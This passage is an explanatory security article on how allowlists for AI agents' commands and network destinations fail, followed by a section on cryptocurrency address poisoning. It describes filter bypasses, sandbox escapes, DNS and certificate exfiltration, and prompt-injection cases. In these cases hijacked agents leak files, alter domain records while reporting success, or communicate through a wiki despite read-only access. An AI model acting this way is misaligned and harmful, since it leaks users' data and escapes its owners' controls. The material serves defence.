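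Docker traces the technique to research from 2020, when an attacker already needed access to the victim's machine to use it. Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.3 in January 2026 by requiring approval for anything its parser could not classify. Cursor's developers had already called the list "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended the sandbox in a statement that HiddenLayer published about a different flaw.

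### Programs that run other code

Programmers want an agent to test its own work, so they tend to approve the commands that run tests, build the project and check its style. Formal, a software company whose engineers use Claude Code, examined what these approvals allow. Tests are code, so an agent that is allowed to edit files can write a test that starts any program. Formal found similar routes through code generators, build scripts and a style checker whose configuration file can contain code. Some development servers run an edited file as soon as it is saved, so the agent doesn't need a permitted command to run code there.

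In these cases the command may be the one the user meant to approve, with no suspicious options. The harm comes from a file, and the checker would have to analyze the whole project to find it.

The file may also come from someone else. OSV's *CVE-2026-67623* records that Mistral Vibe, before version 2.23.3, ran git's status command inside any project the user opened. The command only reports what has changed, but git can first run a program named in the project's own configuration. Anyone who used Mistral Vibe in a hostile project therefore ran the attacker's program.

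Formal also asks whether a command allowlist might still make unwanted commands less likely. Its engineers expect that a model would more often propose a forbidden program directly than run it through a build option, but they found no good way to measure the difference. Their expectation is reasonable for an agent that has misjudged its task, but it offers little reassurance against an attacker, who can put the build option in the injected text.

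### The GuardFall survey

The largest published comparison of command checks is Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, from June 2026. It covers eleven popular open-source agents. For each one, Adversa AI located the code that checks commands, called that code directly, and fed it destructive commands in five kinds of disguise:

- extra quotation marks inside a command's name, which the shell removes
- a variable that the shell turns into blank space
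- a nested command that produces the real command's name
- encoded text that one program decodes and passes to a shell
- an ordinary program with a destructive option

When a disguise worked, Adversa AI ran the agent itself with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, planted instructions in material such as a project's documentation, and checked whether the attack altered a marker file. Ten of the eleven agents were exploitable in at least one configuration.

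| Agents | What checks a command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, opencode, Goose | A search of the raw text for listed patterns | Hermes failed against all five disguises; opencode missed 16 of 16 test cases and Goose 22 of 23 |
| Cline, Roo Code | A comparison after splitting the command into words | Cline missed 2 of 13 with its optional allowlist and denylist both on; Roo Code missed 4 of 18 |
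| Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | The user, with no automatic check by default | No protection once automatic approval is on |
| OpenHands, SWE-agent | Nothing, but commands run in a disposable container | The container held; no protection in the optional mode that runs without it |
| Continue | A five-step evaluation | None of 21 disguised commands ran without approval |

"Ten of eleven" overstates what the survey found about matching, because five of the ten agents either had no automatic check to defeat or failed only when the user had switched off the container. The attacks also required the model to comply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a direct request to delete files but issued the same command when it appeared to be a routine step in building the project. Most of the agents were also vulnerable only if someone had turned off the approval prompts, which is normal when agents run unattended.

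The survey is also not mainly about allowlists, and its three worst filters were denylists. An attacker can get past a denylist by disguising a harmful command so that the filter doesn't recognise it, but getting past an allowlist requires making the command look like a particular permitted one, as in the Roo Code and Mistral Vibe flaws. In a small direct comparison, Cline missed 8 of the 13 cases with its denylist alone and 2 with the allowlist added. Adversa AI's live attack on Cline then used one of the remaining gaps, a file-search program that the user had allowed and that can delete what it finds.

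Continue handles text it can't fully interpret differently. It first splits the command into words as the shell would, which removes the stray quotation marks. If a variable remains, it asks the user, whatever the command is. It evaluates any nested command and treats the whole line at least as strictly as the nested part. It also asks the user if one program's output would flow into a shell or another interpreter. Finally, it checks the command against a short list of destructive commands, which it refuses even if the user's settings permit them.

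Continue still misses nested commands inside quoted text and many destructive options. It also prompts the user about much harmless work, such as any command that refers to the home folder through a variable. Its command-line version has an automatic mode that skips these prompts, and in that mode 18 of 24 attack commands ran or would have run. Only the commands on the destructive list stayed blocked. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce the design in two days, but admits that it has no solution to the extra prompts.

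### Network destinations

The check on network destinations can also miss a difference between the address written in a request and the computer that receives the data. A program requests a site by name, the machine looks up a numerical address for that name, and the program connects to that address. The computer there may host several sites, in which case it selects which one responds. A proxy or firewall usually inspects only part of this process.

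Sometimes the check misreads the site's name, as also happens with commands. In May 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in the proxy of Claude Code's sandbox. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), the filter accepted a name if it ended with an approved domain. An attacker could insert a null byte, an invisible character that many programs take as the end of a piece of text, before the approved domain. Software that stopped at the null byte would then read the name of a different site from the one the filter had approved. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that sandboxed code could use the flaw to send private data to any server on the internet. Aonan Guan, who found the flaw, complained that this was the second time in five months that Anthropic had fixed such a hole without an advisory specific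 to Claude Code.

Under the rule in the first section, an empty list should block every request. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the software underneath Claude Code's sandbox, which did not properly enforce network limits when the policy named no permitted domains. Owners who left the list empty to block all traffic were therefore not properly protected. Version 0.0.16 of that software fixed the bug.

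An agent may also be able to get around the filter when the filter reads the site's name correctly. A program normally sends that name unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection, and the proxy uses it to decide whether to allow the connection. The encrypted request that follows can name a different site on the same shared computer, a technique called domain fronting. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach unlisted sites this way. Owners who need a stronger guarantee can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic and reads the inner request, but that proxy can also read everything else the agent sends.

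Looking up a domain name also sends data. The query travels to a server that the domain's owner controls, so a program can hide information in the name it looks up, without connecting to the site. Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, demonstrated this on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, in a sandbox mode meant to isolate them from the network.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and runs code for agents, designed its sandbox to address several of these gaps. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) explains that the firewall runs outside the virtual machine that holds the agent's code, so the code can't alter it. The firewall compares the requested name with the approved domains and the numerical address with a separate list. It also applies the domain rules to name lookups.

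On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a way around the sandbox's allowlist. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes the demonstration, which used a digital certificate, a file that one computer uses to prove its identity to another. AIR designed a certificate that an agent could send to an approved server. Processing the certificate would cause that server to contact the attacker's server. The data left through the approved server, and the sandbox never connected to the attacker's.

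Comparing names and addresses more carefully would not have stopped this, because both belonged to an approved server. The check would have to cover what the agent sends while setting up the connection, or the owner would have to know how every approved server handles certificates. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel needed time and did not yet know how it would fix the flaw. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited it but could not rule that out.

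### Repairs

Developers have tried three main repairs for command checks, and each leaves a different part of the gap open.

The most direct defense is to parse the command fully. A parser isn't enough by itself, since opencode and Mistral Vibe both used one and their checks still failed. It can show that a command contains a variable without showing what value the shell will put there. Better designs therefore stop when they can't resolve part of a command, as Continue does and Cursor has done since its repair. GitHub's Copilot CLI now blocks risky forms of variable replacement even when the user has approved all commands in advance, according to GitHub's *GHSA-g8r9-g2v8-jv6f* (2026). Careful parsing brings C(*t*) closer to what the command text means, but it can't detect a doctored test file or project setting, because neither is in the text. Designs that fall back on an approval prompt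 also depend on users who approve nearly everything.

A second repair is to stop using the shell. The agent's program can pass the program name and each argument separately to the operating system, so that nothing rewrites the line after the check. This removes the mismatch behind the Mistral Vibe and Roo Code flaws. It does not prevent the misuse of a program's options, and Trail of Bits notes that most of the agents it audits already run commands this way. It advises giving the model a dedicated tool for each job and placing a marker before any text the model supplies, so that the program treats everything after the marker as data. Such a marker would have stopped the third of its three attacks. However, a structured request to run a project's tests still runs whatever the tests contain.

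The third repair is to let the operating system enforce the limits while the command runs, as Claude Code's sandbox does. The limits also apply to every program the command starts, so they restrict a malicious test just as they would a direct command. Trail of Bits considers this the most effective defence.

How well a sandbox protects the machine depends on its settings. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command can by default read most of the machine, including files that hold login keys, and it inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment. Local tool servers and hooks run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A program outside the sandbox may also trust a file that the agent wrote inside it, as with the missing settings file in the previous section. Docker reports that Pillar found sandbox escapes of this kind in four coding agents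 in July 2026. Docker's own sandbox has the same weakness by default because the agent works directly on the user's project folder, but an option gives the agent a separate copy.

Sandboxes can also have flaws. In October 2026, Vercel confirmed that a researcher had found one in KVM, the Linux component that keeps its virtual machines apart. The researcher said the flaw let code break out and take full control of the host machine, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Such a flaw is much harder to find than a dangerous option in a search program, and Vercel had offered up to $50,000 for one.

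Pillar concluded from the Cursor case that the industry should drop command allowlists and let agents run anything inside an isolated environment. Docker, which sells such environments, agrees, but its sandbox still has an allowlist of network destinations that the agent may contact. Pillar's proposal in effect moves the list from commands, where the system must interpret a description of an action, to files and connections, where it can check the action itself.

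How far to follow that advice depends on the agent's work. The office agent needs three commands, so the firm could replace its shell with three dedicated tools, restrict their options, and run them in a sandbox that can reach only the four approved sites. A programmer's agent has to run code it has just written, and no list of command names can limit what that code does. For such an agent, the command allowlist mostly saves the user from approval prompts, and the sandbox has to provide the protection.

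## What can go wrong at a destination that is rightly on the list

Suppose the office agent's list of sites has no bad entries and the proxy identifies every site correctly. The courier's site is on the list because the firm books deliveries there. If that site also has a public page for customer reviews, a hijacked agent can post the staff's bank details on it. The proxy will allow the post because the site is on the list, which doesn't restrict who can read what the agent posts there.

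When the manager approved the courier's site, the obvious question was who owns it, but it matters just as much who can write to it and who can read what others have written there. Strangers may be able to do both even if the site's owner is honest and, unless the domain lapses, stays the same.

| Destination | Owner | Who can write to it | Who can read what an agent leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax office's filing service | The tax office | Registered taxpayers | The tax office and the taxpayer who filed |
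| GitHub, which hosts programmers' projects | Microsoft | Anyone with a free account | Anyone, if the project is public |
| Google Forms | Google | Anyone who has a form's address | Whoever created the form |
| Anthropic's service for programmers | Anthropic | Anyone with an access key | The holder of the account that the key belongs to |

For an entry *e*, let R(*e*) be everyone who could end up reading what the agent is able to leave at that destination. For a piece of data *d*, let A(*d*) be everyone entitled to see it. A hijacked agent cannot leak *d* through *e* if

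R(*e*) ⊆ A(*d*).

The tax office's service meets this condition for staff pay records, but GitHub as a whole meets it for almost nothing that a firm wants to keep private. The opposite danger is that the agent will read instructions an attacker has planted on a site, and that risk depends on who can write to the site.

### The Claude Cowork case

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user has chosen and the domains on an allowlist. Anthropic's API was on the list because Cowork cannot work without it. The API also stores uploaded files in whichever account the accompanying access key belongs to.

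In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use this. PromptArmor, which looks for security flaws in AI products, gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and added a file of the kind people download from online forums. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. When the user asked for an analysis of the documents, Cowork uploaded a loan estimate, including financial figures and parts of social security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic.

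PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, leaked customer records through the same service in a second test.

Johann Rehberger had already reported this weakness in Claude's chat product on 25 October 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a matter of model safety, but five days later accepted that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger warned that users might think the default network setting was safe because it was labelled as allowing only package managers, the services from which programmers download code. An attacker could take up to 30 megabytes in one upload. Anthropic had still not fixed the flaw when it launched Cowork.

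Anthropic first responded to PromptArmor by promising to update Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gave a fuller account in May. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now considers "capability grant" a better description, because allowing a domain also allows every function the agent can reach through it.

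To fix the flaw, Anthropic put a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine for its session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to run on the user's side because a request from Cowork looks the same as any other customer's when it reaches Anthropic's servers.

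Anthropic also concludes that defences in the model could not have helped, because they had nothing unusual to detect. But Claude refused Rehberger's injected instructions for some time, apparently because they contained an access key, until he reworked them. So the model could sometimes detect the attack, but not reliably.

### Services that host many parties

PromptArmor returned to the subject in May with advice for people writing their own lists. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) poses four questions about a domain, which come to roughly this:

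- Does the service give its customers their own addresses, where an attacker could watch what arrives?
- Does it accept content from anyone with a key, so that an attacker could supply the key?
- Can an agent submit content to a place inside the service that an attacker controls?
- Does someone untrustworthy control the domain itself?

People approving a site tend to consider only the last of these, but several of the most common allowlist entries fail one of the others. Coding agents need npm, a public registry of code packages, to install their projects' dependencies. Anyone with a free account can publish there, so a hijacked agent could publish private data as a package. GitHub has the same problem, and an attacker can also leave further instructions there for the agent to fetch. The domain that hosts Google Docs also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker can create a form there and read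 whatever the agent submits.

Wildcard entries cause a similar problem. Amazon and Microsoft rent out storage and computers at addresses that share a parent domain. Someone who wants an agent to reach one storage folder may approve the whole parent domain, which also covers any address an attacker rents from the same company. PromptArmor advises approving the exact address instead. This takes little effort, but it works only where each customer has a separate domain name. GitHub puts all its public projects under one domain name and distinguishes them by the rest of the address, which a list of domains doesn't cover.

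A permitted service may also pass data on. Many messaging apps fetch any page linked in a message to show a preview. PromptArmor warns that if a hijacked agent puts private data into a link to the attacker's site, the app may deliver the data before anyone clicks. Willison (2026) describes a related Microsoft case from May, where an agent could send messages containing images stored on outside sites. Opening such a message sent a request to the outside site, and that request could leak links for downloading the user's files. In both cases the agent contacts only the permitted messaging service. The request that leaks the data comes from another machine, where the agent's allowlist doesn't apply.

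### Planted text in a trusted source

A company might reasonably let an agent read the log of its website's firewall, since a reputable provider hosts the log and the agent may need it to investigate attacks. But the firewall copies text from each suspicious request it blocks into the log, so anyone on the internet can write to the log by sending a request that the firewall will block.

At DEF CON in August 2026, the security startup Tenet demonstrated an attack it calls Ghostjacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes the main demonstration, in which a company's analyst asked an agent to review requests blocked by Cloudflare, which runs firewalls and manages domain records for websites. The agent mistook text the attacker had planted in those requests for a genuine finding, changed the company's domain records to point to the attacker,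 and reported the problem as resolved. The attacker could then receive the company's web traffic and email. Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

Tenet found the same weakness at two services that collect reports of software faults. At Datadog, an attacker could submit false alerts with a key that companies often leave visible in their web pages. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys. At Sentry, the service's AI, Seer, processed a false error report and presented the attacker's suggested fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent that relied on Seer's answer then ran the attacker's program.

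The number of exposed companies is much less certain. Coker (2026), in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access*, reports Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are vulnerable. Tenet sells protection against hijacked agents, and its estimate seems to rest on how many of these companies use the products, which is 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog. A customer is exposed only if it also lets an agent that reads the logs change settings or run commands. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet counted at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, of which six were confirmed members of the Fortune 500. That is just over 1% of the Fortune 500, though Tenet may not have been able to see every such setup.

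Tenet advises companies to block outgoing connections by default, which would stop an agent from downloading an attacker's program. The block helps less if the program is on npm and npm is on the list. It does not prevent the Cloudflare attack, because the harmful change goes to Cloudflare, which the agent has to contact to do its job. The three providers fixed what they could, but Tenet says they acknowledge that they cannot fix the problem on their side. A security log is of little use if it leaves out what the attacker sent, so the agent's owner has to limit what the agent can do after reading the log.

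### Rules for paths, methods and accounts

A more detailed network rule can allow only part of a site, or only some kinds of request. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) describes such rules in OpenShell, its software for containing agents. OpenShell's proxy decrypts a request and checks its path (the part of the address after the domain name) and its method (which distinguishes fetching a page from sending content). An owner could let an agent download from a service but not upload to it, or restrict the agent to the firm's own projects on GitHub. OpenShell also ties each destination to named programs, so the package installer might be able to reach npm when a script written by the agent cannot. NVIDIA's page is a product description and gives no test results.

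Someone has to learn how each service arranges its addresses and update these rules when that changes. Blocking uploads doesn't make access read-only, because fetching a page sends its full address to the site. PromptArmor points out that an ordinary page request can submit an answer to a Google form. Agents that researchers believe belonged to OpenAI used a public wiki to communicate even though their web access was apparently meant to be read-only, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026).

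Binding a destination to one account, as Anthropic did for Cowork, reduces R(*e*) to the people who can read that account. Rehberger had recommended this in the original report. The change was relatively easy for Anthropic because it issues the tokens and runs the service that accepts them. A firm that wanted the same protection for several outside services would need a check that handles each service's way of identifying users.

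The check must also confirm that a token belongs to the current session, because a genuine token can come from elsewhere. Tenet found that Claude Desktop's network gateway accepted a token that an attacker had taken from their own environment and placed in a document. SC Media reports that Anthropic had fixed the flaw by the time of Tenet's talk. Even a correct check offers little protection if the user's account can publish publicly. An agent confined to the firm's own GitHub account could still put the staff's bank details in a public project.

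### OpenAI's check on links

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough to prevent data leaks through web addresses. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts at a trusted site may end at an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which lead to approval fatigue.

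ChatGPT therefore checks the exact address instead of judging the site. OpenAI runs a crawler, which explores the public web as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. The agent may open an address automatically only if the crawler has recorded it. For any other address, the system tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user. In some cases the user sees the information that would be sent and can refuse, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*.

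The check assumes that an address recorded without knowledge of a conversation is unlikely to contain private data from it. This is reasonable for a single address, but a series of addresses can still encode private data, because the agent may choose which public page to open next based on what it has read. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that Rehberger described this problem in 2023 and that OpenAI acknowledges it.

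The remaining leak is slow because a choice among *N* indexed pages reveals at most log₂ *N* bits. An attacker with 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, learns about five bits, or one character, per request. That is enough to steal a short password, but a 30-megabyte file, which Rehberger's earlier attack on Claude could take in one upload, would need more than 40 million requests. Rehberger suggests slowing the leak further by caching each page or by refusing to open the same address twice in a session.

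The check also interrupts legitimate work, since useful addresses often contain something about the user. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a car-search link that reveals the user lives in London. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation of every link to sites that have asked OpenAI not to index them. The check doesn't cover files that an agent uploads, and OpenAI does not promise that an indexed page is free of planted instructions. The check also has to run everywhere the product opens links, and Rehberger found that an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

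### Inspecting contents and withholding data

Another approach is to inspect the data itself. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*, describes a feature that Anthropic launched in August for business customers. Before Claude processes a prompt or the result of a tool call, the text goes to a server that the customer controls, which allows or denies it. Customers can connect their existing products for detecting sensitive data, and can first run the system without blocking anything to see what it would catch. Such a check could keep the staff's bank details from reaching the model, or stop a poisoned log entry. It would not inspect data that a program sends directly from the agent's machine to a permitted site.

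Inspection has the same weakness as a denylist, because a filter can only stop what it recognises. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent read the employee's cloud login keys, encoded them and sent them to an outside address. A filter that searches outgoing traffic for keys may not recognise them once they are encoded. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's network and file access would have stopped the attack. It still favours inspecting tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay, because a log made afterwards would show only a successful, authorised request.

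An agent cannot leak data it has never had, whatever its allowlist permits. After the Ghostjacking report, security advisers quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommended that companies map every source that outsiders can write to, including support tickets and error reports. They also recommended that agents reading these sources have read-only access, and that a person approve changes to important systems such as domain records. Read-only access addresses Tenet's Cloudflare attack but not exfiltration, since a read-only agent may still hold private data and be able to fetch a web page.

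For the office agent, every incoming email is text from an outsider. The firm could take away its access to the spreadsheet of staff details, but then someone else would have to answer employees' emails about their pay. Taking away its ability to make payments would be harder, because the bills arrive by email. The firm could instead use two agents, one that reads the mail and has no other tools, and another that makes payments and never sees the mail.

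The protection then depends on what the first agent can pass to the second. Anthropic warns that a system may trust another agent's output more than the raw text behind it. Seer's endorsement helped Tenet's attack in this way. If the first agent can pass on only a supplier chosen from the list, a numeric invoice number and an amount, an attacker can still falsify the bill but has no field for writing an instruction.

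## Address poisoning in cryptocurrency payments

An agent that can only pay suppliers on a fixed list cannot pay a stranger. Many people who pay in cryptocurrency keep no such list. They copy the address from their last payment to the same person, so their payment history serves as an unofficial allowlist. This allowlist is weak because anyone can add an address to it by sending them a small payment.

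In address poisoning, an attacker adds an entry to the user's transaction history with an address that looks like one the user has paid before, then waits for the user to copy it by mistake. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, and no bank can reverse the payment.

### How a payment history becomes an allowlist

A blockchain is a public record of payments that many computers keep jointly. Users pay through a wallet, a program that holds their keys and usually shows their past payments. On the Ethereum blockchain, an address is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f). Binance Smart Chain (BSC), where payments cost much less, uses the same format. These addresses are hard to remember, and most programs show only part of them. *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports how three popular wallets displayed addresses in January 2025. MetaMask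 and Phantom showed the first four and last four digits, and Trust Wallet showed the first two and last four.

In *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack*, Guan and Li (2024) identify this shortening as the feature attackers exploit. Ethereum users also tend to reuse their addresses, so an address copied from an old payment usually still works. Most Bitcoin addresses receive money once and spend it once, so there are fewer reused addresses to copy, but Lopp describes the same attack on Bitcoin in *Bitcoin Address Poisoning Attacks*.

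The attacker watches the public record of payments. When Alice pays Bob, the attacker finds or creates an address that begins and ends like Bob's and puts it into Alice's history, usually within minutes. There are three ways to do this. In a tiny transfer, the attacker sends Alice a trivial sum from the lookalike address. In a zero-value transfer, the attacker records a payment of nothing from Alice to the lookalike address, which popular currencies on Ethereum allow without her consent because no money moves. In a counterfeit transfer, the attacker records a payment from Alice to the lookalike address in a worthless currency the attacker created, often copying the name of a real currency and the exact amount Alice paid Bob. The last two make it look as if Alice has already paid the attacker's address.

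The history fails as an allowlist because strangers can add entries to it and the user checks only the ends of each address. The attack needs both faults. If Alice compared every digit, she would see that the new entry isn't Bob's, and if strangers couldn't add entries, she would never come across the lookalike.

Attackers have automated all of this. *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum*, published by Etherscan, which runs a website for browsing Ethereum's records, describes a user who made two transfers and received more than 89 alerts about planted transfers. The article also shows an address that received 13 planted transfers within a couple of minutes of one genuine payment, because rival attackers were competing to have their own lookalike addresses copied.

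### What eight matching digits prove

Suppose Alice checks that the first four and last four digits of an address match Bob's. Each digit has 16 possible values, so a random address matches all eight with probability 1/16⁸, or one in 4,294,967,296. Alice will almost never see such an address by accident, which makes the check feel safe, but an attacker can generate addresses for free until one matches. This takes about 4.3 billion tries on average.

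That is not many for a computer. Tsuchiya and colleagues measured how fast various machines generate addresses. From their speeds, the search would take:

- about 15 hours on a laptop, at 81,660 addresses a second
- about two and a half hours on a server's ordinary processors, at 460,665 a second
- just over eight seconds on the same server's graphics processor, at 516 million a second

Attackers can also look for many targets at once. If *r* is the number of addresses they would be happy to imitate and *d* the number of digits that must match, the expected number of tries is roughly

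16ᵈ / *r*.

With a million targets, an eight-digit match for one of them takes about 4,300 tries, a fraction of a second's work for the laptop.

Each extra digit a wallet shows multiplies the attacker's work by 16, but attackers have already matched well over eight. Three of the four largest groups in the study reached 14 matching digits, which Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate would cost about $43 in rented computing. The other group reached 20, at a cost of up to $1.7 million, which it could afford because its thefts had brought in over $4 million more than it spent on transactions. Matching all 40 digits of a single target would take about 10⁴⁸ tries, far more than any hardware can make. Alice would need to check the middle digits to tell the two addresses apart, and her wallet leaves them out.

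A larger alphabet also makes matching addresses take longer to find. Bitcoin addresses commonly use 58 symbols, so matching eight characters takes 58⁸ tries, about 30,000 times as many as with 16 symbols. The graphics processor would take three days instead of eight seconds. A thief hoping for a large payment might well wait that long.

### Two years of measurements

Tsuchiya and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, searched Ethereum and BSC records from July 2022 to June 2024. Their program found payments in the main stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to stay at one dollar. It then checked the next 20 minutes of the sender's history for one of the three kinds of planted transfer involving a lookalike address, defined as one that shared at least the first three and last four digits with the real recipient's. It counted a theft only if the sender later sent real money to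 the lookalike address.

The team tested the program on labelled addresses that Guan and Li had collected. After both teams agreed to remove some mislabelled addresses, the program found 97.2% of the lookalikes and raised no false alarms. Two of the researchers also checked the 30 largest thefts on each chain by hand and found no errors.

The program found 270 million planted transfers aimed at 17 million addresses, and 6,633 successful thefts worth at least $83.8 million. In the study, "victims" means all 17 million targeted addresses, but only about 5,500 addresses lost money.

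| | Ethereum | BSC |
|---|---|---|
| Planted transfers | 17,365,954 | 252,703,515 |
| Addresses targeted | 1,330,948 | 16,107,774 |
| Successful thefts | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Addresses that lost money | 1,502 | 4,004 |
| Total lost | $79,344,412 | $4,490,804 |
| Planted transfers per theft | about 10,000 | about 51,600 |
| Average loss per planted transfer | $4.57 | 1.8 cents |
| Approximate cost of planting one | $1 | 1 cent |

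The university's security institute, CyLab (2026), puts the success rate at roughly one in 10,000. That is correct for Ethereum, but the rate for both chains together is about one in 41,000.

The last two rows explain why anyone bothers with an attack that nearly always fails. Let *p* be the chance that a planted transfer leads to a theft, *V* the average amount stolen and *c* the cost of planting. The attacker profits on average if *pV* > *c*. On Ethereum, *pV* was $4.57 against a cost of about a dollar. On BSC it was just under two cents against a cost of about one. (These costs leave out the computing needed to make the addresses.)

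A few very large thefts account for most of the average amount stolen per planted transfer on Ethereum. The median theft was about $2,160, while the largest was $20 million. The 30 largest totaled $53.5 million, and without them the average falls to about $1.49 per planted transfer, not far above the cost. Nicolas Christin, one of the researchers, compared the attack to "buying lottery tickets that cost pennies". The eight largest groups all made money on Ethereum, but some smaller groups lost money.

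Attackers improve their odds by choosing whom to target. Addresses that held more money, made more payments or made larger ones received more planted transfers. Among targeted addresses, the rank correlation between the number of stablecoin payments and the number of attacks was 0.7. A firm whose agent paid large bills in stablecoins every day would therefore be an attractive target. People can miss a lookalike address even when sending large sums. One user sent nearly $2 million to a lookalike and then, without noticing the mistake, sent another $2 million within ten blocks, or about two minutes.

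The $83.8 million is a minimum because the study counted only losses in the main stablecoins. It recorded the attempt behind one of the best-known thefts, in May 2024, but not the loss of about $70 million, because the victim paid in a token backed by bitcoin.

*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes that theft. The study covers transfers of ether, Ethereum's own currency, and 100 other tokens from November 2022 to May 2025, and accepts a match of three digits at each end of an address. It found about 56.4 million planted transfers and 4,209 thefts worth $166.3 million, or $2.95 per planted transfer. Fewer than half of the thefts were worth $1,000 or more, but those made up 99.7% of the money stolen.

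In 29 cases, the victim paid the attacker from an address the attacker had never targeted. The victim had paid the same person from two addresses, and the attacker had poisoned only the other address's history. Cleaning up one wallet's history therefore may not protect a person or firm that has several wallets.

### What happened when fees fell

If *c* falls, attackers can profit from histories where *pV* is smaller, those of people who are less likely to make a mistake or have less to lose. The average Ethereum theft was $45,653, so a planted transfer that costs a dollar breaks even if one in about 45,700 succeeds. If the fee falls to a sixth of that, one in 274,000 is enough. On BSC, cheap transactions had already led attackers to plant almost 15 times as many transfers as on Ethereum, with far less stolen per transfer.

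Ethereum cut its fees on 3 December 2025 with an upgrade called Fusaka. Etherscan found that between the 90 days before the upgrade and the 90 days after, transfers of less than a cent rose from 4.2 million to 29.9 million in the stablecoin USDT and from 2.6 million to 14.9 million in USDC, while larger transfers stayed relatively stable. Coin Metrics' *Ethereum’s Post‑Fusaka Activity Surge* estimates that stablecoin transfers of under a dollar rose from 3–5% to 10–15% of all Ethereum transactions.

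These figures include all dust (tiny transfers), not just poisoning attacks. Etherscan notes that currency swaps and other ordinary activity also produce dust, but it believes that much of the dust it saw was poisoning. Coin Metrics found one address that had sent nearly three million dust transfers, worth about $5,175 in total, to over a million recipients, and it's hard to think of an honest reason to do that.

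Counting dust transfers also misses most of the older attacks. In the Carnegie Mellon data for Ethereum, less than 2% of planted transfers were tiny, and the rest were zero-value or counterfeit. Some of the growth in dust may therefore come from attackers changing methods. By January 2025, Trust Wallet and Phantom hid zero-value and counterfeit transfers but still displayed tiny ones, which gave attackers a reason to switch as soon as they could afford to.

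*There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) examines transactions that, apart from the fee, leave every balance and every program's stored data unchanged. Address poisoning accounted for 53% of these on Ethereum between September 2023 and July 2025, excluding failed transactions. Such transactions, including failed ones, were only 2.6% of Ethereum's total. The definition excludes dust transfers because they move a little money.

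Losses are a better measure of harm than either count. The Defiant's *Fusaka Upgrade Fuels Record Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) reports researcher Andrey Sergeenkov's finding that victims lost over $63 million in just over two months after the upgrade, compared with $4.9 million in a similar period before it. One victim lost $50 million of that in a single transfer on 19 December, a theft that CyLab's live monitoring system also detected. Without that transfer, losses were $13.3 million, or 2.7 times those in the period before the upgrade.

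The smaller increase is the more reliable sign of a trend, because the $50 million came from one person's mistake. Over the same months, Sergeenkov's count of dust transactions rose from about 30,000 a day to 167,000. Leaving out the $50 million, each dust transaction brought in about half as much as before. But fees had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level, so dust transactions brought in more per dollar of fees.

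### Test payments

Careful users often test an address with a small payment before sending a large one, and the test can trigger the attack. Dau and colleagues reconstruct the theft of May 2024, in which the victim first sent the intended recipient 0.05 ether, possibly as a test. Within minutes, the attacker had used a lookalike address to plant a zero-value transfer and a transfer of 0.05 counterfeit tokens. About an hour later, the victim sent the $70 million to the lookalike address.

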